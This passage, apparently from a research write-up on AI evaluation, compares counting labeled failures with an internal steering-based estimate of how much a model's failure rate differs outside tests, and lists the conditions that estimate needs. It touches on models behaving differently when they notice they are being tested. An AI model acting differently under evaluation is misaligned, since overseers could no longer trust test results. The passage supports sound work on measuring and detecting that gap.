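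Detecting a rise of 1.5 points by counting failures would take many labeled answers. Starting from a failure rate of 18%, one would need roughly 10,000 from each source for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. An internal estimate might need far fewer, but it depends on several conditions:

- The steering should stay within the range that ordinary prompts produce, since the effect of a very large change may not be proportional to that of a small one.
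- Random directions of the same length, added at the same layers, should have little effect.
- The measured behavior should be the one the tests were about, not the model's comments about being tested.
- The list of directions should be fairly complete, because a direction that nobody has found adds nothing to the sum.

Measuring β only on tests would not be enough, because the same change can have a different effect on other inputs, as it did in the small models that judged strings of parentheses. Someone would also have to repeat the steering on a sample of real conversations and check the answers.
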